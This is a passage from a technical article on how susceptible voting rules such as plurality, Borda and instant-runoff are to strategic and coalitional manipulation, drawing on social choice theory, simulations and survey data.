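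Under instant-runoff voting, a coalition could manipulate 17 per cent of elections with three candidates, 34 per cent with four and 61 per cent with six. Xia's formula gives instant-runoff voting and plurality the same rate, Θ(1), because that notation does not distinguish a probability of one sixth from a probability of 1.

### The perturbed culture

Impartial culture makes most rules look equally bad because it favours no candidate. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, compared three rules in a model with a favoured candidate, the perturbed culture, which Williamson and Sargent introduced in 1967. Each voter independently adopts the ranking 1, 2, …, m with probability θ and otherwise draws a ranking uniformly at random. The model ranges from impartial culture at θ = 0 to full agreement at θ = 1.

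In a large electorate, candidate 1 wins under plurality whenever θ is positive. The expected share of voters who rank this candidate first is

θ + (1 − θ)/m.

Only voters with random rankings can prefer another candidate, say 2, to candidate 1, and half of them do. If all of these voters rank 2 first, candidate 2 gets a share of (1 − θ)/2. The coalition therefore succeeds if

(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m.

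Multiplying by 2m and collecting the terms in θ gives

θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

For three candidates the threshold is 1/7, or about 14 per cent. It rises to 1/5 for four candidates and approaches 1/3 as more are added.

As the electorate grows, the actual shares get closer to the expected ones, so the probability that some coalition can manipulate tends to 1 below the threshold and to 0 above it. Durand proves that this convergence is exponentially fast. He calls the change at the threshold a phase transition, by analogy with a magnet that loses its magnetism above a certain temperature. His simulations suggest that the probability exactly at the threshold tends to a limit between 0 and 1.

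At θ = 0.1 with three candidates, for example, candidate 1 gets 40 per cent of first places and the others get 30 per cent each. But 45 per cent of voters prefer candidate 2 to candidate 1, and candidate 2 wins if they all vote for 2. With 10,000 voters, candidate 1 leads by about 1,000 votes under plurality. The chance that a single voter can manipulate the election is then below 10^−30, while the chance that some coalition can is above 99.999 per cent.

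### Why runoffs are harder to manipulate

In the two-round system, the two candidates with the most first places go on to a second round. Candidate 1 would win that round against anyone the coalition might support, so the coalition must keep candidate 1 out of it. That requires lifting two other candidates, c and d, above candidate 1's share of θ + (1 − θ)/m. No honest voter outside the coalition ranks c first, because they all prefer candidate 1 to c. Candidate d already has a share of (1 − θ)/(2m) from such voters. The coalition must supply the rest from its own share of (1 − θ)/2, so it needs

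2(θ + (1 − θ)/m) − (1 − θ)/(2m) ≤ (1 − θ)/2,

which simplifies to θ ≤ (m − 3)/(5m − 3). The threshold is 0 for three candidates, 1/17 for four and 1/11 for five.

For instant-runoff voting, the threshold is 0 for any number of candidates. Suppose k candidates remain in some round, including candidate 1 and the coalition's candidate c. Candidate 1's share of the first places is θ + (1 − θ)/k, which is above the average of 1/k, so candidate 1 cannot be last. The coalition cannot reduce this share, because its members all prefer c to candidate 1 and so none of their honest ballots counts for candidate 1 while c remains.

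Durand defines a Super Condorcet Winner as a candidate whose share of first places is above average in every set of candidates that includes them. Such a candidate wins under instant-runoff voting, and no coalition can change that by voting strategically. In the perturbed culture, a large enough electorate almost certainly has a Super Condorcet Winner if θ is positive, however small.

In 2026, Durand calculated the threshold for all the standard rules based on rankings. The table shows some of the results. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise.

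| Voting rule | Threshold for θ | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | Limit for many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-round system | (m − 3)/(5m − 3) | 0% | 9% | 20% |
| Maximin, Schulze, ranked pairs | 1/7 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Nanson, Dodgson | (m − 2)/(4m − 5) | 14% | 20% | 25% |
| Plurality | (m − 2)/(3m − 2) | 14% | 23% | 33% |
| Black | 1/4 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
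| Borda | (m − 2)/(m + 1) | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Veto | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Copeland's method has the same threshold as Black's rule if there are at least five candidates. With fewer, its threshold depends on how it breaks ties.

Maximin's threshold does not depend on the number of candidates. A coalition that supports candidate 2 cannot improve 2's share against candidate 1, which is (1 − θ)/2. Its only option is to push candidate 1's share against some third candidate below that, by ranking the third candidate above 1. Candidate 1 still keeps the voters who prefer 1 to both of the others, a share of θ + (1 − θ)/3. The two shares are equal at the threshold, θ = 1/7.

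Borda becomes easier to manipulate with more candidates because burying becomes more powerful. Each voter with the reference ranking gives candidate 1 only one point more than candidate 2, but a coalition member can put 2 first and 1 last, which gives 2 a lead of m − 1 points when there are m candidates. With 20 candidates the threshold is 86 per cent, so about 7 per cent of the voters can overturn the result even when nearly everyone else has the reference ranking.

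### Coalition rates in surveys and real ballots

Real voters' preferences are not one popular ranking plus random noise, so the thresholds need testing against actual preferences. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, built 126,637 three-candidate elections from 610 German surveys from 1977 to 2008. In a typical survey, about a thousand people rated a list of politicians, and each set of three politicians made one election. Green-Armytage had earlier done the same with American surveys from presidential election years. The table gives the share of these elections that some coalition could manipulate.

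| Voting rule | German surveys, 3 candidates | American surveys, 3 candidates | American surveys, 6 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 2% | 3% | 22% |
| Maximin | 15% | 28% | 57% |
| Plurality | 23% | 29% | 70% |
| Coombs | 34% | 66% | 99% |
| Borda | 38% | 55% | 92% |

The people surveyed had no obvious reason to lie, since their answers did not decide an election. But many of these contests, such as those between three politicians from the same party, would not occur under any party system, so the percentages are a better guide to how the rules differ than to how often elections can be manipulated.

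These rates do not fall as the electorate grows. In one of Green-Armytage's spatial models, where voters prefer candidates whose positions are closer to their own, coalitions could manipulate plurality in 16 per cent of three-candidate elections with nine voters and 21 per cent of those with 2,559. A single voter has fewer opportunities to manipulate in a larger electorate, but a coalition grows along with the lead it has to overturn.

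Durand used two datasets on larger groups. The first contains ballots collected by the organization FairVote from 162 American instant-runoff elections, which had between 1,560 and 299,107 voters. The second contains 2,243 elections built from Netflix ratings, with films as candidates and users' ratings as votes. To break ties and complete unfinished rankings, he made several randomly perturbed copies of each election.

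| | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| Has a Condorcet winner | 99.3% | 99.98% |
| Has a Super Condorcet Winner | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| No coalition can manipulate instant-runoff voting | 95.9% | 96.3% |

Coalitions could therefore manipulate instant-runoff voting in about 4 per cent of these elections, and nearly all of the others had a Super Condorcet Winner. The FairVote ballots are imperfect evidence of honest preferences, because some voters may have voted strategically and many did not rank every candidate.

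In the 2026 study, Durand checked whether the thresholds predict which rules coalitions can manipulate more often. With five candidates, the predicted order closely matched the observed one in both datasets. The model was less accurate for Coombs and for Bucklin's rule, which compares candidates by their median rank. The model also predicted that the two-round system would become more manipulable than maximin with more than nine candidates, but in the Netflix data this happened at seven or eight. The thresholds do not predict how often manipulation is possible, and it was possible much less often in the political elections than for the films.

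Instant-runoff voting loses much of its advantage when voters' opinions lie along a single left-right line. *New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014) reports that its resistance to manipulation seems to fail for such preferences, and Green-Armytage's simulations show a similar change. With six candidates and 99 voters spread over four independent issues, coalitions could manipulate instant-runoff voting in 19 per cent of elections and maximin in 49 per cent. With a single issue, the figures were 73 and 74 per cent.

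The problem arises when a centrist candidate has few first-place votes. Suppose that 40 of 100 voters support the left, 25 the centre and 35 the right. The centre is eliminated, 15 of its supporters prefer the left to the right, and the left wins by 55 to 45. All 35 right-wing voters prefer the centre to the left. If six of them rank the centre first, the right is eliminated with 29 votes to the centre's 31, and the centre beats the left by 60 to 40.

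### Can a large coalition act together?

These rates assume that a coalition forms whenever it could succeed. Critics object that thousands of strangers cannot coordinate their ballots and that nothing binds them to a plan. Green-Armytage and colleagues acknowledge that other measures could account for a coalition's size, its margin for error or the temptation for some members to defect. They still prefer to study coalitions in large elections because a single voter is so rarely decisive there.

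Whether the objection matters depends on how complicated the plan is. Under plurality, every member of a coalition can cast the same ballot. Nader's supporters in the example need to know only that Bush and Gore are the two leading candidates, which they can learn from an opinion poll. Each can then decide to vote for Gore without contacting the others.

Green-Armytage measured how often such a simple plan is enough to change the winner. He assumed that everyone who prefers a particular challenger to the winner ranks that challenger first and the winner last.

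| Voting rule | Share of manipulable elections where the simple plan works |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 100% |
| Borda | 97% |
| Maximin | 96% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 67% |
| Two-round system | 55% |

The need to coordinate therefore does little to protect plurality, Borda and maximin from manipulation. It gives more protection to runoff systems, which are already the hardest to manipulate. In the perturbed culture with five candidates and θ = 0.05, one of Durand's successful plans for the two-round system requires about 63 per cent of the coalition to rank candidate 2 first and 37 per cent to rank candidate 3 first. Individual voters cannot learn from a poll which of these groups to join, but a party could divide them by giving different advice to different districts. Australian parties already hand out cards that show their supporters how to number every candidate on the ballot.

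There is also indirect evidence that voters coordinate on a large scale. Countries that use plurality tend to have two dominant parties, a pattern known as Duverger's law. Green-Armytage suggests that this may be largely because plurality so often rewards voters for deserting third candidates and rewards those candidates for staying out of the race.

The coalition rates assume that everyone outside the coalition votes honestly, but public information is available to those voters too. In the Borda example, Bush's 49 supporters can elect him by moving Gore to last place. If the 24 voters who rank Gore, Bush, Nader anticipate this and move Bush to last place, the scores become 98 for Bush, 99 for Gore and 103 for Nader. Nader then wins, although 97 of the 100 voters prefer Gore to him.

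## If a single voter can rarely gain by lying, is it rational to vote honestly?

A voter does not know how everyone else will vote, so they judge a lie by its expected gain, which is the chance that it changes the winner multiplied by how much they care about the change. In a large electorate this chance is small, and several researchers have argued that honesty is therefore close to the best a voter can do. The expected gain is indeed small, but an honest ballot is just as unlikely to affect the result.

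### Small expected gains

Gabriel Carroll's *A Quantitative Approach to Incentives* measures a voting rule by the most that any voter could expect to gain by lying. Utilities run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. A voter may hold any belief under which the other ballots are independent draws from a single distribution.

Suppose that a supporter of C votes under plurality with 10,000 other people, ties go to A, and she believes that each of the others is equally likely to vote for A or B. The chance of a tie is then 0.8 per cent, so switching to B gains her at most 0.008. If she instead believes that A has 55 per cent support and B has 45, the gain is about 10^−24. With n voters, no belief of this kind allows a gain of more than order 1/√n under plurality, and most allow far less. Carroll compared rules by the largest gain that any such belief allows, and found that several rules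 with a reputation for resisting manipulation do worse than plurality. Because this measure uses the belief that makes lying most attractive, it can rank rules differently from a count of manipulable profiles.

Azevedo and Budish's *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (2017) proposes a similar test for markets and other systems that act on people's reports. A system passes if, for any belief of Carroll's kind that gives every possible report some chance, the gain from lying becomes negligible as the number of participants, n, grows. If lying has any fixed drawback, such as the effort of working out how to do it, honesty is then optimal once there are enough participants. A 2016 version of the paper proves that the gain falls almost as fast as 1/√n if nobody would ever prefer another participant's outcome to their own.

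Every anonymous voting rule passes this test, because all voters get the same winner and so cannot envy each other. But Azevedo and Budish conclude that the test is not useful for voting. The Wharton business school allocates courses with a system that passes the test, and tells its 1,600 students that they cannot influence the prices. A student who lists the wrong courses still gets the wrong courses, so honesty has a clear advantage. In a large election, a single ballot, honest or false, almost never changes the result. Azevedo and Budish therefore suggest a stricter test, which voting rules fail. It also requires that some false report would leave a participant clearly worse off, however many others take part.

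*Threshold Strategy-Proofness* makes the same connection for votes on quantities, such as a budget divided among several purposes. For anonymous rules and voters whose utility changes smoothly, the gain from lying becomes negligible in large electorates if and only if each voter's influence does.

### Adding chance to the count

Carroll's voters are uncertain about the other ballots, but Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, ask for a guarantee that holds even for a voter who knows all of them. They call a rule ε-strategy-proof if no lie can raise any voter's expected utility by more than ε, whatever the other ballots are. The rarity of near-ties doesn't help a rule meet this standard, because under any rule that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers, some voter at some profile can, by lying, replace a winner worth almost 0 to them with one worth almost 1.

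Birrell and Pass therefore add randomness to the count. Under their method, an alternative's chance of winning depends on how many ballots would have to change for it to win under the original rule. The chance falls steadily as this number rises and reaches zero at a fixed threshold. In their example with 100 million voters, three alternatives and ε = 0.001, the method always elects the original rule's winner if the margin of victory is more than 12,500 ballots.

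In that example, if A and B are almost level, changing one ballot shifts B's chance of winning by about 1/48,000, compared with a possible shift from 0 to 1 under ordinary plurality. A voter who knows the exact count therefore gains far less from lying than under plurality. But the randomness also lets a ballot have a small effect at thousands of possible leads, and these effects add up to the one large effect they replaced. So a voter who knows only that the lead could be anything up to a few million votes gains about as much from lying as under plurality.

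The guarantee cannot be much stronger than this. Birrell and Pass prove that if ε shrinks faster than 1/n, the only voting rules that qualify are lotteries over rules that each depend on one voter or have only two possible winners. Gibbard had found the same for rules that are completely immune to manipulation.

Another approach requires honesty to be exactly optimal, but only for voters with beliefs of the kind Carroll assumes. This requirement still rules out most methods. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) shows that an anonymous rule that meets it, along with a weak unanimity condition, must be close to drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice.

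*Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) avoids this result by assuming that voters think in rounded probabilities. It combines a rule under which lying gains very little with a second rule that punishes lying, and chooses between them at random. The second rule could, for example, draw one ballot and elect its first choice with probability 2/3 and its second choice with probability 1/3, so that a false ranking hurts the voter whenever their ballot is drawn. If there are n voters and this rule decides one election in n, the expected loss from lying is of order 1/n². Honesty is then exactly optimal if the gain from lying under the first rule is smaller than this loss. The paper uses this method to build versions of plurality and instant-runoff voting for large electorates.

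### An honest ballot needs a near-tie too

These results bound the gain from lying, but voters must compare ballots. An honest vote for C also changes the winner only in a near-tie, so the better ballot is the one that could change the winner in the likelier near-ties. McKelvey and Ordeshook set out the calculation in *A General Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (1972). For each pair of candidates, the voter multiplies the chance that one vote decides between them by the difference in utility, and adds up the results.

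Suppose that a voter in a plurality election gives candidate A a utility of 0, B 0.8 and C 1. Suppose also that a near-tie between A and C has probability q, as does one between B and C, while a near-tie between A and B has probability 100q.

| Near-tie between | Probability | Gain from voting for B | Gain from voting for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100q | 0.8 | 0 |
| A and C | q | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | q | −0.2 | 0.2 |
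| **Expected gain** | | **79.8q** | **1.2q** |

Voting for B is worth 66.5 times as much as voting for C. A larger electorate makes q smaller but doesn't change this ratio, as long as the relative chances of the near-ties stay the same.

With these utilities, a near-tie between A and B only has to be 1.75 times as likely as either of the other near-ties for B to be the better vote. If it is 100 times as likely, B is the better vote for every supporter of C except those who think B almost as bad as A, giving B a utility of about 0.03 or less.

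A voter can often estimate the ratio without knowing q. Suppose a forecast puts A and B level and C 18 points behind both, with a standard error of 6 points on each gap. C would have to beat the forecast by three standard errors to catch either rival. Under a normal distribution, a tie with C is then at least 90 times less likely than a tie between A and B.

The ratio also depends on how other people vote. *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993) requires voters' expectations about the result to match the votes they lead to. Suppose 40 per cent of voters support A, 30 per cent B and 30 per cent C, and the supporters of B and C like each other's candidate almost as much as their own. If everyone expects a race between A and B, C's supporters switch to B, who wins by 60 to 40. If everyone expects a race between A and C, B's supporters switch to C, who wins by the same margin.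 If everyone expects B and C to be level, neither group has a reason to switch, and A wins. Each expectation turns out to be correct, so people with the same preferences may have good reason to abandon their favourite in one election and not in another.

### How much does honesty cost?

The voter in the example loses 78.6q by voting honestly. In an electorate of a million, a near-tie between A and B might have a probability of one in 50,000, which makes q one in 5 million. If the voter would pay $10,000 to have C win rather than A, a vote for B is worth about 16 cents to them and a vote for C about a quarter of a cent. Voting honestly therefore costs them just under 16 cents. If they would pay even 20 cents to avoid misreporting their preferences, they should vote for C.

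Birrell and Pass reason that approximate guarantees are enough because slight discomfort about lying, or the effort of finding a lie that works, can outweigh a small gain. But the same argument applies to voting at all. If a gain of 16 cents is too small to justify the trouble of lying, it is also too small to justify a trip to the polling station. People who vote in a large election must therefore have some motive other than their own expected gain from the result.

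Which ballot they should cast depends on why they vote. Someone who votes to declare support for C can do so only by voting for C. Someone who votes out of a duty to take part fulfils that duty with either ballot, so even a tiny difference in expected gain is a reason to choose B.

A third motive is concern for other people. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan argue in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007) that this concern can make voting worthwhile in an electorate of any size, because the chance of a decisive vote falls roughly like 1/n while the number of people affected grows like n. Suppose the voter in the example thinks that, compared with A, C would be worth $100 to each of a million people and B would be worth $80. An honest ballot then has an expected cost to those people of about $1,570. The expected cost is the same with ten million people if a near-tie is one tenth as likely.

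So because near-ties are rare, voters who care only about their own benefit lose little by voting honestly. The same isn't true of voters who care about everyone's benefit. If they think C has almost no chance, they have a substantial reason to vote for B.

### Lies that can backfire

The calculation assumes that the voter knows what a false ballot will do. A lie can also backfire. *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?* (Slinko and White, 2008) shows this for voters who know everyone's honest preferences but not how many like-minded voters will also lie.

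In one example, 94 voters use the Borda rule. Honest ballots give B 99 points, A 96 and C 87. The 17 voters with the ranking A, B, C can try to elect A by reporting A, C, B. Each voter who does this moves one point from B to C.

| Voters who report A, C, B | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 99 | 87 | B |
| 4 | 96 | 95 | 91 | A |
| 8 | 96 | 91 | 95 | A |
| 10 | 96 | 89 | 97 | C |

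Between four and eight liars get their favourite elected, but ten or more elect their last choice. Slinko and White call this overshooting. They call it undershooting when too few liars produce a worse result than honesty would, as happens in some other elections. A strategic vote is safe if it never leaves the voter worse off than an honest one, however many like-minded voters cast the same false ballot.

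They also show that voters can overshoot when they vote strategically in a two-round system. In an example with 23 voters, B beats A in the runoff if everyone votes honestly. If two of the four voters who rank the candidates A, B, C vote for C in the first round, B is eliminated and A, their favorite, wins. If all four do so, A is eliminated and C, their last choice, wins.

Under plurality with a fixed tie-breaking order, supporters of C who switch to B cannot overshoot in this way, because extra votes only help B. The danger of accidentally electing a last choice therefore discourages lying more under Borda and two-round voting than under plurality.

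In *Non-dictatorial Social Choice Rules Are Safely Manipulable*, Slinko and White prove that any non-dictatorial rule with at least three possible winners has a profile where some voter has a safe strategic vote. They imagine a public figure who calls on supporters to vote a certain way without knowing how many will do so. If the strategic vote is safe, the figure can make the call without risking a worse result.

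### How many ballots must a voter know?

A voter may also be unsure of the other voters' preferences. *It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman and colleagues, 2025) measures the smallest number of other ballots that a voter must know to have a safe lie in at least one situation. A lie is safe if it never hurts the voter, whatever the unknown ballots contain, and sometimes helps. The measure equals the number of voters, n, if the voting rule is immune to manipulation.

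Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, studies rules that use only voters' first choices. Suppose such a rule is anonymous, elects any alternative that everyone votes for, and never makes the winner lose because a voter switches to it. Then the minimum number of other ballots a voter must know to lie safely is at most n/2, rounded up, where n is the number of voters. Plurality reaches this limit. With 101 voters, someone who has seen only 50 of the other ballots can never lie safely, because the remaining 50 voters could always vote in a way that makes the liar's favourite lose because of the lie.

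A rule with few manipulable profiles can still be easy to manipulate when measured by how many ballots a voter needs to know. The unanimity rule with a status quo, which elects a fixed alternative unless every voter chooses the same other one, has very few manipulable profiles. But Yoshimura shows that knowing one other ballot can be enough to lie safely. Suppose a voter likes P best, then Q, then the status quo, and learns that someone else has voted for Q. P can no longer win, so the voter may as well vote for Q, which either elects Q or leaves the status quo in place.

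Yoshimura also considers a version of the earlier rule, which adds up numbered votes and elects the candidate whose number is the remainder after division by 3. In this version a unanimous choice always wins, but almost every profile is still manipulable. With at least four voters, though, a voter must know every other ballot to lie safely, because if even one is unknown, an honest vote might elect their favourite.

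| Rule, with ten voters and three alternatives | Share of manipulable profiles | Known ballots needed for a safe lie |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity with a status quo | 0.02% | 1 |
| Plurality | 28% | 5 |
| Remainder rule | more than 99.99% | 9 |

These numbers apply to voters who refuse to take any risk. In an electorate of a million, a plurality voter would have to know 500,000 ballots before a lie could be safe, and no opinion poll can provide that. But the voter in the earlier example accepts a small risk, because voting for B instead of C gains 80q in near-ties between A and B and loses only 1.4q in other near-ties. The voter can tell from a poll that this risk is worth taking.

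### Measuring the gain instead of counting profiles

Eggers and Nowacki (2024), in *Susceptibility to Strategic Voting*, compare plurality with instant-runoff voting. They take voters' preferences from national election surveys, model a voter who is uncertain about the result, and calculate how much that voter can expect to gain by casting the best ballot instead of the honest one. The expected gain is smaller under instant-runoff voting.

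The example with A, B and C shows a likely reason. Under plurality, an honest vote for C is wasted in a near-tie between A and B. Under instant-runoff voting, the honest ballot C, B, A passes to B once C is eliminated, so the voter can help B beat A without abandoning C. Manipulation is still possible, but it usually depends on the order of elimination, and predicting that order takes more detailed information than seeing which two candidates are ahead.

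Expected gains depend on utilities, which ballots do not reveal. A lie that makes a voter's third choice win instead of their last may matter a great deal to one person and hardly at all to another with the same ranking. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) deals with this by giving each voter a utility between 0 and the number of pairs of alternatives. It studies rules that return a whole ranking instead of one winner. Its incentive ratio is the largest factor by which a lie can multiply a voter's utility. The ratio is infinite if a voter who would get 0 by voting honestly can gain anything by lying. Otherwise, it is at most the number of pairs, which is 10 for five alternatives.

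Berker and colleagues avoid utilities by using the measure described earlier, the number of extra copies of an honest ballot that a lie is worth. They call this manipulation leverage, and they count a number of copies as enough to match the lie only if any larger number would also be enough. They also calculate it for rules other than Borda, plurality and instant-runoff voting.

| Voting rule | Manipulation leverage | With 5 candidates and 10,001 voters |
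|---|---|---|
| Borda | m − 2 | 3 |
| Plurality | (n − 1)/2, rounded up | 5,000 |
| Maximin | about n(m − 2)/(m − 1) | about 7,500 |
| Instant-runoff voting, Black's rule | n − 1 | 10,000 |
| Veto | unlimited | unlimited |

Under veto, an honest ballot gives a voter's first and second choices the same number of points, so no number of copies of that ballot can help the first overtake the second. A false ballot that ranks the second choice last can help the first overtake it.

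Among rules that award fixed points for each place on the ballot, either Borda or plurality always has the lowest leverage, and in large electorates it is Borda. Berker and colleagues also prove that leverage is at least (n − 1)/2 under any anonymous rule that follows the majority when voters submit only two different rankings, which includes all Condorcet methods. This bound doesn't apply to Borda, because a narrow majority's first choice can lose under Borda if the minority ranks it last.

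The measure lets a voter compare working out a lie with driving like-minded neighbours to the polls. Under Borda with five candidates, bringing three such neighbours who vote honestly is always at least as good as telling the best lie. This remains true when every voter can choose between lying and adding three honest ballots, whatever the others do. When leverage grows with the electorate, there may be no number of extra honest ballots that guarantees this, even with only three voters.

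Under instant-runoff voting, extra honest ballots can even hurt the voters who cast them. In an example with 27 voters, one voter can change the winner from their fourth choice to their third by lying. Adding three copies of that voter's honest ballot would elect their second choice, but adding ten would elect their last.

In the plurality example with A, B and C, a vote for B is worth 66.5 honest votes in expectation, far fewer than the worst case of 500,000 with a million voters. A voter with low leverage may still gain by lying, but a few more honest supporters would do as much good.

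### How many people vote strategically?

Researchers usually identify strategic voters by comparing whom survey respondents say they prefer with whom they vote for. *Measuring Strategic Voting in Multiparty Plurality Elections* (Blais, Nadeau and colleagues, 2001) estimates from a survey that about 3 per cent of voters in the 1997 Canadian federal election, which used plurality in each district, deserted their favourite for strategic reasons.

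This figure is a share of all voters, including those whose favourite was a leading candidate and who had no reason to vote for anyone else. If a fifth of voters support a candidate who is well behind, 3 per cent of the whole electorate is 15 per cent of that group, so most of them still vote honestly. Blais, in *Why Is There So Little Strategic Voting in Canadian Plurality Rule Elections?* (2002), gives two reasons: many supporters of weaker parties strongly preferred their own party to the alternatives, and many overestimated its chances.

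Both reasons fit the expected-gain calculation, but a strong preference justifies an honest vote by itself only if it is extreme. When a near-tie between the two leaders is 100 times as likely as the other near-ties, the preference is strong enough only if the voter sees almost no difference between the leaders. Voters who misjudge the chances, or who get satisfaction from supporting a favourite, probably account for much of the remaining honest voting.

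Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, distinguish strategic voters, who consider where their vote could make a difference, from those who actually vote for someone other than their favourite. Using results from a Japanese general election, they estimate that 63 to 85 per cent of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent of these chose a candidate other than their favourite. For the rest, the honest vote was also the best one. A low rate of false ballots is therefore weak evidence that voters value honesty, since it may only show that few of them could gain by lying.

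In markets and school admissions, Azevedo and Budish found documented cases of serious misreporting only in systems where a participant can gain by lying even when there are many others. Strategic voting is an exception. By their test, no anonymous voting rule rewards lying when there are many voters, yet some plurality voters still vote for someone other than their favourite in elections where one vote has almost no chance of deciding the result.
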